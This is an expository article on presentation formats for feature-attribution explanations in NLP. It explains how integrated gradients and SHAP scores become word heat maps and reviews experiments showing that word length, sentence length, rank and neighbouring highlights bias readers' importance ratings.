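# Presentation formats for feature-attribution explanations and their effects on human judgment

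## What a word heat map shows and how its effects are measured

A feature-attribution explanation gives each part of a machine-learning model's input an attribution score, which many papers call a saliency score, for its influence on the model's output. For text, software usually presents the scores as a word heat map, which shows the original sentence with a coloured background behind each word, stronger where the score is higher. Developers use these heat maps to find errors in models, and some products and research prototypes show them to people who must decide whether to accept a model's answer.

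In an invented example, a restaurant review reads "The waiter was horribly rude to us". A sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, labels it negative. An attribution method gives the seven words, in order, the scores 0.02, 0.20, 0.03, 0.60, 0.60, 0.02 and 0.05. A heat map of the sentence colours "horribly" and "rude" strongly, "waiter" faintly, and the other words barely at all.

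### Calculating the scores

Two methods supplied the model-based scores in the main experiments on how people read word heat maps: integrated gradients and SHAP.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. The method compares the real input with a baseline that stands for the absence of information. For text the baseline can be a row of zeros in place of each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The score of input feature *i* is

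$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where *F* is the model's output, *x* the input and *x′* the baseline. In plain terms: move from the baseline to the real input in small steps, measure at each step how fast the output changes with feature *i*, average those rates, and multiply by the distance the feature has moved. A toy network in the same paper illustrates the need for averaging. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so a method that looks only at the slope there gives no credit to the only feature there is. Integrated gradients averages a slope of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, multiplies the result by 2, and arrives at 1, the full change in output.

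SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who built it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. With *N* as the set of all features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here *f(S)* is the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known. The attribution for word *i* is the average change in output when that word is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the words one at a time. Seven words have 5,040 orders and 128 subsets, and each additional word doubles the number of subsets, so software approximates the sum for longer texts.

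Suppose, leaving the other five words aside, that "horribly" and "rude" each raise the output by 0.40 alone but by 1.20 together. Whichever word is added first contributes 0.40 and the other contributes 0.80, so each word averages 0.60 over the two orders, which is its score in the example. The heat map doesn't show that the words have an extra effect in combination.

Under both methods, the scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the real input and a reference value. Integrated gradients uses the output for the baseline as the reference, while SHAP uses a base value, the model's average prediction before any feature is known. The example scores sum to 1.52. If they are in log-odds and the base value is zero, which means even odds, the classifier's predicted probability of a negative review is about 82%.

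However, two methods can agree on the total and still divide it differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the first rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change in output to the first input, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally between the two. The researchers call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

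### From score to colour

Several choices lie between these numbers and the screen, and each of them can change what a reader sees.

The first concerns the unit of attribution, the piece of input that receives one score. Language models read tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. Integrated gradients yields a value for every dimension of a token's embedding, and the open-source library ferret adds these up to get one score per token. The token scores then have to be converted into word scores. If a model splits "horribly" into "horrib" and "ly", for example, the two tokens might score 0.45 and 0.15. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's Sequence Salience, a tool that sums the scores within a word, sentence or paragraph, which would give "horribly" 0.60. Inseq, a library for text-generating models, by default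 keeps the score with the largest absolute value, so "horribly" would get 0.45 and look weaker than "rude".

A heat map can merge tokens into units much longer than a word. The *text plot*, the word heat map in the SHAP software library, joins neighbouring tokens that interact strongly. It also shows as one unit any passage that the calculation did not split, and leaving passages unsplit reduces the number of model runs. In the library's demonstration on film reviews, one such unit covers 82 tokens and has a single score of 1.306.

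The scores are then normalised to fit the available colour range. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) divided the SHAP scores for all its sentences by 0.405, the largest score in the data, so that the strongest word got the strongest colour. Scaling each text by its own maximum instead makes a mild review whose top word scores 0.10 as vividly coloured as the complaint about the waiter. SHAP uses a common colour range when it plots several texts together, which keeps them comparable.

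The encoding is the visual property that carries the score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, used the saturation of red, from white at a score of 0 to pure red at 1. Captum, an open-source attribution library, uses lightness. Its code first clips every score to the range from −1 to 1, then colours positive scores green, lowering the lightness from 100% (white) by up to 50 percentage points as the score rises to 1. Applied to the example, with and without normalising, that rule gives these values:

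| Word | Attribution score | Lightness, raw score | Lightness, score divided by 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 99% | 99% |
| waiter | 0.20 | 90% | 84% |
| was | 0.03 | 99% | 98% |
| horribly | 0.60 | 70% | 50% |
| rude | 0.60 | 70% | 50% |
| to | 0.02 | 99% | 99% |
| us | 0.05 | 98% | 96% |

Clipping matters more when scores are large. In SHAP's film-review demonstration, the words "But", "lovable" and "impressive" score 2.49, 2.385 and 2.222. Without normalisation, Captum's clipping rule would colour all three the same green.

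Negative scores need their own colour, and tools use different ones. In Captum, green means that a word supports the class being explained and red means that it counts against it. In SHAP's text plot, red marks text that raises the output and blue marks text that lowers it, so a reader who moves from one tool to the other has to reverse the meaning of red. Captum also makes negative words paler than positive words with scores of the same size. A score of −0.60 has a lightness of 76%, compared with 70% for a score of 0.60. Some methods give scores with no direction, and for these the Learning Interpretability Tool, a model-inspection program, switches to a purple scale, according to its tutorial *Salience Maps for Text*.

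The sign also depends on which class the map explains. "Rude" has a score of +0.60 for the class "negative review", but in a two-class model it would have a score of −0.60 on a map for the class "positive review". A positive score therefore doesn't mean that the word is pleasant, although an untrained reader could easily assume it does.

### Who uses these displays

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) distinguish four audiences for explanations: developers, operators such as doctors who act on a model's output, validators such as auditors, and the subjects of decisions, such as patients. They match gradient-based attribution and methods such as SHAP to developers and validators. For operators and subjects, they suggest counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would alter the output.

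Much of the available software fits that division. Tenney and colleagues built Sequence Salience for people who write prompts for language models. In their example, a developer's system recommends a quiche as "worth trying" to a diner who cannot eat eggs. The developer selects that sentence and sees a dark highlight on one line of a worked example about onion soup in the prompt. The next line recommends the soup to someone who dislikes onions. The developer corrects the prompt and runs the model again. Misreading the highlights does little harm here, because the user can test any suspicion within seconds. The Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial proposes a similar use in quality assurance, where an engineer traces a wrong search result to the words that drove it.

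Other displays are shown to people who are less able to check them. DataRobot, a commercial machine-learning platform, colours phrases red or blue by their effect on a prediction, with brighter colours for stronger effects. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists laypeople, developers and researchers among the intended users of its toolkit. The toolkit includes verbalisation, in which a language model turns the scores into sentences, because lay users find attributions over many features hard to understand. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants assessed highlighted words as an explanation of why an AI system had identified a review as fake. Most disliked the highlights, mainly because they came without any connection to the system's reasoning, but a few valued them for speed.

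### Faithful scores and correct readings

An explanation of this kind can fail in two places. The scores may misrepresent the model, or the reader may misunderstand the scores.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the two usual tests. The comprehensiveness test removes the highest-scoring words and measures how far the model's confidence falls. The sufficiency test keeps only those words and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Both tests are indirect, since a sentence with words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

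In one example from the Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial, the attributions may not be faithful to the model. A classifier labels a film review negative, and two methods give conflicting scores to the words "actress" and "her". Integrated gradients gives both a positive score. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for many copies of the text with words removed, gives both a small negative score. Replacing the words with "actor" and "his" leaves the prediction and its confidence almost unchanged, which suggests that neither word mattered much for this review.

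None of these tests involves a reader. Schuff and colleagues point out that people can misunderstand even an entirely faithful explanation. For example, a reader might conclude that "horribly" mattered more than "rude" because its coloured box is twice as wide, even though 0.60 is exactly the right score for both words. Experiments have found errors of this kind, with word length among the causes. A reader can also understand a map's scores perfectly when the scores themselves misdescribe the model.

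Presentation formats concern the second gap, between score and reader, which researchers can study without resolving the first. In their initial experiments, Schuff and colleagues assigned random scores to the words, which makes it easier to tell whether participants read the display. A participant who already believes that "rude" is the most important word may answer correctly when the scores are real without looking at the colours. If the scores are random, the full stop may be the darkest item, and only someone who reads the display will know that.

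### Four kinds of outcome

Studies of explanation formats measure different things under similar names.

**Perceived importance** is a reader's rating of how much a word mattered to the model after seeing the explanation. Schuff et al. and Jacovi et al. both asked participants to rate how important they thought a given word was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 0.60 has no correct equivalent on that scale, so the analysis checks whether anything other than the score influences the ratings. If "horribly" and "rude" have equal scores but their ratings differ systematically with word length, the display has distorted the information.

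**Simulatability** is how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's output. A participant might see the heat map for the waiter sentence and then guess the label for "The waiter was slightly rude to us". This is harder than reading a colour off the map, because the scores describe one input and the participant must apply them to another.

**Decision accuracy** is how often people reach the right answer with the AI's help. Studies measure it along with **reliance**, which is how often people follow the AI's suggestion, because people with the same reliance can differ in accuracy. For example, if the AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person who follows it on exactly those 80 gets all 100 right. Another person who also follows it on 80 cases, but chooses them without regard to whether the AI is correct, has the same 80% reliance but accepts about 16 of the 20 wrong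 suggestions (over-reliance) and rejects about 16 of the 80 right ones (under-reliance). That person gets about 68 cases right, fewer than by always agreeing. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists more than twenty studies that measured task performance and only two that measured reliance.

**Self-reported understanding or trust** comes from questionnaires. It is easy to collect, and many tool builders report it. Dhaini and colleagues asked 20 people to rate their toolkit on five-point scales, and the average was above 3 on every criterion. Those ratings cover ease of use and satisfaction but don't measure whether anyone read a heat map correctly.

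A format can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another because each has different requirements. Bars with printed numbers might convey 0.60 exactly but not help a person predict how the classifier will score "not rude". A person who can predict the classifier perfectly may still be unable to tell when it is wrong, which a good decision requires. Conversely, a crude highlight that exaggerates "rude" could improve decisions by drawing attention to the right part of a long review.

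Confidence can also rise without any gain in knowledge. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes user studies in which rule-based or example-based explanations made people more likely to follow an AI even when its prediction was wrong. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes comparative research in which people's ratings of a system's explainability correlated strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy at the task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warned that proxy tasks, in which participants predict the AI's output instead of making their own decision, can also mislead. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared useful explanations with placebic ones, which mostly restated facts from the instructions, and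 concluded that researchers should not rely on subjective ratings without objective measures.

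## Word length, sentence length and other influences on perceived importance

Schuff and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether a reader's rating of a word's importance depends on anything besides its attribution score. Colour, which represents the score in a heat map, had by far the largest effect, as intended, but word length also affected the ratings. Sentence length, order of presentation, sentiment, capital letters and grammatical role had effects in some of the experiments.

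The researchers chose which factors to test with three kinds of bias in mind. Visual bias comes from how people see the display. For instance, a long word has a larger coloured box than a short one. Belief bias comes from readers' ideas about which words should matter, including the assumption that a model reasons like a person. Learning effects are changes in people's ratings as they see more explanations.

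### The three experiments

The first experiment used 150 sentences from English online reviews, such as "Great Service, Thanks Don." Each had no more than about 11 words and punctuation marks. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each saw all the sentences in a different random order. They were told that redder words had more influence on a sentiment classifier. For each sentence, they rated one randomly chosen word by answering "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'Don' was to the model?" A rating of 1 meant "not important at all" and 7 meant "very important".

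The software gave each word and punctuation mark a random score between 0 and 1, with new scores for each participant. The same word therefore appeared in many shades, and long words had the same mix of colours as short ones. If participants gave long words higher ratings on average, colour could not be the reason. The researchers also used a monospaced font, in which every character has the same width, so that the size of each coloured box depended only on the number of characters.

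Participants had no practice round because the researchers wanted to see how ratings changed with experience. Three trap sentences in the last two thirds of the session checked whether people were still paying attention. The researchers replaced one person who failed all three. The experiment produced 7,500 ratings. The researchers dropped 50 that took a minute or longer and eight for words of 20 or more characters, leaving 7,442 for analysis.

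The second experiment repeated the procedure in German with 25 participants, who gave 3,750 ratings. The colours supposedly explained the decisions of a fact-checking system, and the sentences were longer. The scores were again random.

The third experiment returned to English reviews but used integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment model. Its 60 participants, none of whom had taken part in the first experiment, gave 9,000 ratings across three displays. The results below cover only the plain heat map, which each participant saw for 50 of their 150 sentences, for a total of about 3,000 ratings.

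### How the statistical model works

Schuff and colleagues used an ordinal generalised additive mixed model because simple averages are unsuitable for these data. The step from a rating of 2 to 3 may not mean the same as the step from 5 to 6. Each participant also gave many ratings, so the habits of a few generous raters could be mistaken for an effect of the words.

The model first gives each rated word a latent score, a position on a continuous scale of perceived importance. For participant *i* and sentence *j*, the latent score is a sum:

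$$\eta_{ij} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{saturation}_{ij}) + f_2(\text{word length}_{ij}) + \dots + b_i + c_i\,\text{saturation}_{ij} + d_j + e_j\,\text{saturation}_{ij}$$

The first term is a baseline. Each *f* is a smooth curve that the software estimates from the data. The software penalises bends, so a curve becomes a straight line, or flat, unless the ratings support a more complicated shape. The dots stand for the curves of the other numerical factors, a fixed amount for each type of capitalisation and each grammatical role, and interactions between pairs of factors. With an interaction between word length and saturation, for example, length can affect the ratings more for dark words than for pale ones.

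The last four terms are random effects, which account for differences between participants and between sentences. For participant *i*, the term *b* raises or lowers all the ratings, and *c* changes how steeply they rise with colour. The terms *d* and *e* do the same for sentence *j*. In the English experiment with random scores, participants differed greatly in their general level of rating and in their response to colour. The analysis found no significant differences of either kind between sentences.

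Six thresholds then divide the latent scale into the seven possible ratings. In the same experiment the thresholds were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.10 and 9.22. A latent score of 6 lies between the fourth and fifth thresholds, so the most likely rating is 5. Other ratings remain possible, because the model allows for random variation around the latent score. In the usual logistic version, the probability of a rating of *k* or lower is

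$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_k-\eta)}}$$

where *θ* with subscript *k* is the *k*th threshold. For a latent score of 6, the formula gives a 45% chance of a rating of 5, a 24% chance of a 4 and a 21% chance of a 6.

With this procedure, the researchers only have to check whether a curve, such as the one for word length, is flat, so they don't need a correct rating for each attribution score. If the word-length curve slopes, length has affected the ratings in a way the colours don't account for. However, the procedure can't show which of two differing ratings is right.

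### Which effects appeared in which experiment

The table gives the F statistic for each factor. F compares an estimated effect with the uncertainty around it, so a larger value generally means stronger evidence of an effect. Results marked "n.s." were not significant at the 5% level.

| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour saturation | 728.87 | 148.11 | 283.34 |
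| Word length | 4.18 | 3.92 | 4.16 |
| Sentence length | 1.75 | 1.77 | n.s. |
| Order of presentation | 2.09 | 2.47 | n.s. |
| Rank of the score within its sentence | 4.44 | n.s. | 2.09 |
| Sentiment of the word | 1.62 | not tested | n.s. |
| Word frequency | n.s. | n.s. | 2.32 |
| Position in the sentence | n.s. | 2.81 | n.s. |
| Capital letters | n.s. | 7.62 | n.s. |
| Grammatical role | n.s. | 2.57 | n.s. |

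Besides colour, only word length had a significant effect in all three experiments. Sentence length, order and rank each had one in two of the experiments, and the remaining factors each had one in a single experiment. Jacovi and colleagues found the effects of word length and order again with Wikipedia sentences.

A missing effect in the third column is weak evidence that the factor doesn't matter, because the plain heat map received fewer than half as many ratings in that experiment as in the first. Order was especially hard to test because all participants in the third experiment saw the sentences in the same sequence, so the effect of a sentence's position was confounded with the effect of its content.

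With 29 tests in the table, one or two would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction, a strict safeguard against this, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The effect of sentiment (p = 0.0065) is the only significant result that would not pass the corrected threshold.

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) compared several ways of highlighting words in medical articles based on a language model's attention scores. Participants generally rated the highlights' helpfulness at about 3 out of 5 or lower. These ratings measure helpfulness rather than perceived importance, so they neither confirm nor contradict the effect of word length.

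### Word length and coloured area

In the English experiment with random scores, perceived importance rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. In German, it rose and levelled off at around 15 characters. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the results differ because German words, many of which are compounds, tend to be longer.

They attribute the rise to the size of the coloured box. At the same score, the box for "horribly" (eight characters) is twice as large as the box for "rude" (four characters).

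Ratings depended mostly on saturation and changed only modestly with word length, so readers can't be judging importance mainly by colored area. If they judged purely by width times saturation, they would rate "horribly" at 0.60 saturation (8 × 0.60 = 4.8) above "rude" in the strongest possible red (4 × 1.00 = 4.0), simply because "horribly" is longer.

If the area explanation is right, length should also matter less for pale words, because a word with a score near zero has an almost white background and no visible box. The researchers found an interaction between length and saturation in both experiments with random scores. This fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because a significant interaction shows only that the effect of length varies with saturation.

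Box area also does not explain why English ratings fell for words longer than eight characters, since those words have the largest boxes. Length interacted with both word frequency and order of presentation. The fall for long words became steeper until about the 55th sentence and then weakened. Schuff and colleagues partly attributed the weakening to a general rise in ratings over the session, but left the steepening to future work.

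Most websites and documents use proportional fonts, in which an "m" is much wider than an "i". If area is the cause, a word's printed width should matter more in these fonts than its number of letters, but the experiments did not test this.

### Comparisons with other words in the sentence

Participants also judged a colour partly by comparing it with the other colours in the sentence. The evidence is that words ranked lower by score within their sentence received lower ratings, even after the analysis accounted for their actual colour.

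In the example sentence, "waiter" has a score of 0.20 and ranks third, behind "horribly" and "rude". If those two words scored only 0.10, "waiter" would rank first with its colour unchanged, and the finding suggests that people would then rate it higher. One participant described rating by rank in the sentence "Absolutely amazing job!" The participant counted four levels of highlighting, decided that "Absolutely" was the third darkest, and gave it a 3.

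Comparing colours in this way can be reasonable, because some software scales each text by its own highest score, so the colours show only how large each score is relative to that maximum. In these experiments, however, a given saturation always stood for the same score.

Rank had no significant effect in German, possibly because the German sentences were longer. When a sentence contains many random scores, a word's rank closely follows its score. For example, a word with a score of 0.60 will usually rank a little above the middle. Rank then varies little independently of score, which makes a separate effect of rank hard to detect.

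In both experiments with random scores, participants also gave lower importance ratings to words in longer sentences. Schuff and colleagues point out that a longer sentence usually contains a wider range of colours, which may discourage people from giving very high ratings. With random scores, a word at 0.60 has a 36% chance of being the darkest in a three-word sentence (0.6 × 0.6) and about a 1% chance in a ten-word sentence.

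Belief could also contribute to this effect, since a person may reasonably assume that each word matters more when there are fewer of them. One participant who saw a review consisting of the single word "best" thought that the only word in a review should be important, but rated it 2 because its colour was so light.

Some people seemed to treat a very light colour and no visible colour as separate categories, although the scores have no such boundary. One person gave a symbol a rating of 1 because it had "no color code around it at all". Another guessed that the model "probably didn't even notice" a surname with little visible colour. In the waiter example, "The" and "to" have scores of 0.02 but would look white to most readers, who might conclude that the classifier had ignored those words.

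### Changes over the course of the session

Ratings rose as participants worked through the sentences. In English, the rise was almost linear and continued to the 150th sentence. In German, it levelled off after about half the sentences.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that people avoid the top of the scale at first, in case stronger colours appear later, and use the higher ratings more freely once they have seen more of the colour range. The German sentences were longer and showed more coloured words at a time, which may be why those participants settled into using the scale sooner.

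This kind of learning effect matters when someone reviews a model by looking at only a few heat maps. The first few maps may leave a weaker impression than identical maps seen later. Two reviewers who see the same cases in different orders could also disagree about which cases show the strongest influence. Practice examples that cover the full colour range might reduce the problem, but the experiments deliberately left practice out, so they don't show how many examples would be enough.

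### Sentiment, capitals and grammatical role

The researchers measured sentiment with a dictionary of words scored from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Participants gave the lowest importance ratings to words that were very slightly positive and higher ratings to words with stronger sentiment in either direction. So at equal saturation, a word like "rude" would tend to receive a higher rating than a neutral word like "waiter".

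Schuff and colleagues interpret this as attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one. On this account, participants judge which words would matter to a person deciding whether the review was positive, because that is much easier than judging what mattered to a classifier. Some comments fit this interpretation. One participant saw that the full stop in "Room was amazing." was red but could not see why it would be important, and gave it a 3.

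Capital letters had a significant effect only in the German experiment. Compared with lower-case words, words with a capital first letter scored 0.41 higher on the latent scale, and words entirely in capitals scored 1.91 higher. For a lower-case word with a latent score of 4, the German thresholds and the formula above give an average rating of about 4.5. A capital first letter would raise that average by about a quarter of a point, and full capitals by about one point. The estimate for full capitals is very imprecise, since its standard error is half its size. German also capitalises every noun, so capital letters are much more common than in English.

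The German participants' ratings also varied with grammatical role. Compared with punctuation marks, time expressions such as "today" scored 1.70 higher on the latent scale, numbers such as "one" scored 1.39 higher, and placeholder words, such as "there" in "there is a problem", scored 1.01 lower. Dates and quantities are often what a fact-checker needs to verify, but they are little help in judging whether a restaurant review is positive. That may be why grammatical role mattered in the German experiment and not in the English ones, though the experiments also differed in language, sentence length and number of participants.

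The evidence is weaker for position in the sentence, which was significant only in German, and for word frequency, which was significant only with integrated gradients.

### How far the ratings move

In the first experiment, the F statistic was about 729 for saturation and about 4 for word length. The evidence for an effect is therefore much stronger for saturation, but F statistics don't measure the size of either effect in rating points. Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, plotted the estimated curves on the latent scale, and readers can use the thresholds to convert these roughly into ratings.

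The latent score rises from about −2 to about 12 between white and full red, which would raise the average rating from 1.3 to 6.9, almost the entire scale. The curve for word length stays between about 5.2 and 6.0. Over that interval, the average rating rises from 4.5 to 4.9. The most likely rating is 5 at both ends, but the proportion of ratings of 5 or higher grows from 51% to 70%. These figures are upper limits because the range of each plot also includes the uncertainty around the curve. Sentence length, order, rank and sentiment have effects of similar size.

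The effect of word length can also be expressed as a change in the attribution score. If the latent score rose evenly with saturation, a latent difference of 0.8 would equal about 0.06 in the attribution score. At most, a long word scored 0.60 would look like a short word scored 0.66. Length would hardly ever make "waiter", at 0.20, seem as important as "rude", at 0.60, but it could easily change the apparent order of two words scored 0.60 and 0.57.

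Small effects can add up. According to Schuff, the combined effect of order and sentence length ranges from about 5.4 to 6.5 on the latent scale, so the average rating for a word of the same colour would be about half a point higher in a short sentence near the end of the session than in a long sentence near the beginning. Word length and word frequency together have a wider range, from about 5 to 7.5, which corresponds to a little over one rating point. However, some combinations of length and frequency must be rare in real text, because very common words are usually short.

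The German plots have wider ranges, at 2 to 2.5 units for length, order and position. However, the German data came from half as many participants, and part of each range reflects the greater uncertainty. The plots therefore don't establish that the distortions were larger in German.

### Misreading or reasonable belief

Participants were asked what mattered to the model, and the colours are only evidence about that. Attribution scores can misrepresent a model, so a sensible person might combine the colour with other knowledge. A participant whose rating doesn't match the colour has therefore not necessarily misread the display.

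Suppose a reader gives 90% of the weight to the displayed score and 10% to prior expectation. "Rude" and "to" both have a displayed score of 0.60, but the reader expected 0.90 for "rude" and 0.10 for "to". The reader's combined estimates are then 0.63 for "rude" and 0.55 for "to". In an experiment, this difference would count as an effect of sentiment or grammatical role, even though the reader saw both colours correctly and only allowed for the chance that the explanation is wrong.

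Some participants clearly read the colours correctly but did not base their ratings on them. In the German experiment, one person rated a punctuation mark 2 and commented that the AI had valued it too highly. This person knew that the displayed score was high but appears to have rated how important the mark should have been, which was not the question. Another gave a punctuation mark a 1, reasoning that such marks have little or no relevance for an AI. That answer does address the question, but it relies on a belief about AI systems in general rather than on the explanation of this particular decision.

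Random scores probably encouraged such doubts, since they often put the strongest colour on a full stop or an article, which looks implausible to anyone who expects a competent classifier. With integrated gradients, the effect of sentiment narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). Participants may have relied less on their own opinions because these maps were more plausible, though the smaller number of ratings could also explain the result.

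Heat maps are most useful when a classifier relies on something unexpected, so even reasonable doubt about them can defeat their purpose. If a model really does base its decisions on punctuation, a reader who dismisses every red full stop as a mistake will miss the fault even though the map is accurate.

The belief that longer words are more important is harder to defend. Hardly anyone would argue that a classifier gives a word more weight because it has more letters. But long words tend to carry more meaning than short ones, many of which are articles, prepositions and pronouns, so a reader who expects meaningful words to matter will favour long words to some extent.

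The statistical model includes grammatical role and word frequency, and in the first experiment sentiment as well, so these factors, not length, should account for most of the difference in expected importance between "to" and "horribly". The same applies to punctuation marks, which are only one character long and which many participants considered irrelevant, because they form their own grammatical category. The controls are imperfect because two adverbs of equal frequency and sentiment can still differ in how informative they are.

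A more direct test would ask one group of participants to estimate the score that the colour represents and another group to judge the word's importance to the model. If length affected both sets of answers equally, belief about the model could not be the cause. Schuff and colleagues asked only the second question, but they also showed the same participants some sentences with bars instead of coloured backgrounds, and the effect of word length disappeared. Readers' beliefs about long words should be the same in either format, so this result is strong evidence that the coloured boxes caused the effect.

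## How neighbouring highlights change the reading of a word

Schuff and colleagues tested properties of the rated word, its sentence and the session, but not the colour of neighbouring words. But readers seldom take in words one at a time. One participant rated "it" in the review "Listened to my problem and took care of it." and commented that the word is meaningless outside the phrase "care of it". Because the spaces between the words had no colour, the participant concluded that the AI had judged "it" by itself, and gave the word a 7.

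Jacovi and colleagues tested whether the colour of a neighbouring word changes how readers rate a word. Their example is a sentence about a company headquartered in New York. A heat map gives "New" and "York" separate scores, and the colour of "New" may affect how a reader rates "York".

They found two opposite effects and named them with terms from psychology. Assimilation moves a word's rating towards its neighbour's score, so a strongly coloured neighbour makes the word seem more important, while contrast moves the rating away from that score, so the same neighbour makes the word seem less important. Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, use the same terms for the direction of any contextual influence on an evaluative judgement.

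### The Wikipedia experiments

The researchers took 150 sentences from English Wikipedia because it contains many multi-word names and fixed expressions. They told participants that the colours explained a model that classifies sentences as fact or non-fact. The rating task was the same as in the earlier experiments.

One experiment used random scores, so the colours of adjacent words were unrelated, and a higher rating beside a dark neighbour couldn't be explained by the rated word also tending to be dark. The researchers recruited 76 people and analysed the answers of the 64 who passed the attention checks. The other experiment used SHAP scores from BART, a real language model that served as the fact-checker. All 36 participants in that experiment passed the checks.

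### When two words count as a phrase

Jacovi and colleagues treated two adjacent words as a phrase, or "chunk", only if the pair passed both a grammatical and a statistical test.

The grammatical test uses a parse tree, a diagram that groups the words of a sentence into larger and larger units. The software moves up one level in the tree from each of the two words. If it reaches the same point both times, the words belong to the same smallest unit and pass the test, as do "highly developed", "more than" and "the UK".

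The statistical test measures collocation, the tendency of two words to occur together. The researchers used φ², the square of the correlation between the two words' occurrences, and calculated it from 7 million Wikipedia sentences. Let *a* be the number of adjacent word pairs that contain both words in the right order, *b* the number with only the first word in its place, *c* the number with only the second, and *d* the number with neither. Then

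$$\varphi^2 = \frac{(ad-bc)^2}{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}$$

In an invented text with one million adjacent word pairs, "ice" comes first in 200 pairs, "hockey" comes second in 150, and 100 pairs are "ice hockey", which gives a φ² of 0.33. "Of" comes first in 30,000 pairs, "the" comes second in 60,000, and 10,000 pairs are "of the". Although "of the" is a hundred times as frequent as "ice hockey", its φ² is only 0.04, because both of its words also occur in many other pairs. To pass the test, a pair had to be above the 87.5th percentile.

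Both the φ² test and the grammatical test are necessary. "Is a" and "footballer who" have high φ² values on Wikipedia but aren't grammatical units, and the grammatical test alone would include "the city", which is hardly a fixed expression.

### Separating the neighbour from the word itself

The researchers used the same kind of statistical model as Schuff and colleagues, with added terms for the neighbours. If *s* is the rated word's score, and *s* with subscript *L* or *R* is the score of its left or right neighbour, the latent score becomes

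$$\eta = \dots + f(s) + g_L(s_L - s,\ s) + g_R(s_R - s,\ s)$$

The curve *f* captures the effect of the word's own colour. Each *g* is a surface that shows how the latent score varies with the difference between the two words' scores and with the rated word's own score. Including the rated word's own score allows a neighbour to matter more for some shades than for others. The software estimates four surfaces, one each for left phrase partners, right phrase partners, unrelated left neighbours and unrelated right neighbours. Only one left surface and one right surface apply to each rating.

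The model still accounts for word length, rank, order of presentation, the other earlier factors and differences between participants. If neighbours had no influence beyond these, the four surfaces would be flat. The researchers dropped ratings of the first and last words in a sentence, 11.7% of the total, because those words have only one neighbour. They also left out the earlier interactions between pairs of factors because they made the model unstable.

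### What the neighbours did

| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | Assimilation (F = 0.51, p = 0.038) | No significant effect (F = 0.00, p = 0.49) |
| Left, unrelated | Contrast (F = 1.50, p = 0.002) | No significant effect (F = 0.00, p = 0.37) |
| Right, same phrase | No significant effect (F = 0.00, p = 0.578) | Assimilation or contrast, depending on the word's own score (F = 1.09, p = 0.01) |
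| Right, unrelated | Contrast (F = 0.47, p = 0.049) | No significant effect (F = 0.20, p = 0.06) |
| The word's own colour | F = 580.89, p < 0.0001 | F = 18.85, p < 0.0001 |

With random scores, assimilation appeared when the rated word had a moderate score, between 0.25 and 0.75. Very low or very high scores seemed to suppress it, perhaps because readers have less doubt about a word that is almost white or fully red. The researchers did not test this explanation.

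Jacovi and colleagues compared the surfaces directly, because a significant effect on the left and a non-significant one on the right would not show that the two sides differ. They found significant differences between left and right neighbours, and also between phrase partners and unrelated words.

In the waiter example, suppose that "rude" has a score of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 and that "horribly rude" counts as a phrase. (A parser would group the two words, but whether they count as a collocation depends on the text used to measure it.) The finding with random scores implies that people will rate "rude" higher when "horribly" scores 0.90 than when it scores 0.10, even though "rude" has the same colour in both maps.

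Without "horribly", the sentence reads "The waiter was rude to us". The left neighbour of "rude" is now "was", which doesn't form a phrase with it, so the prediction reverses. People should rate "rude" lower when "was" has a score of 0.90 than when its score is 0.10. Raising the score of "to", on the right, should also lower the rating of "rude", although the evidence for right neighbours is weaker.

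The influence within a phrase went only one way in this experiment, so the colour of "horribly" should affect the rating of "rude", but not vice versa.

### Why the SHAP results differ

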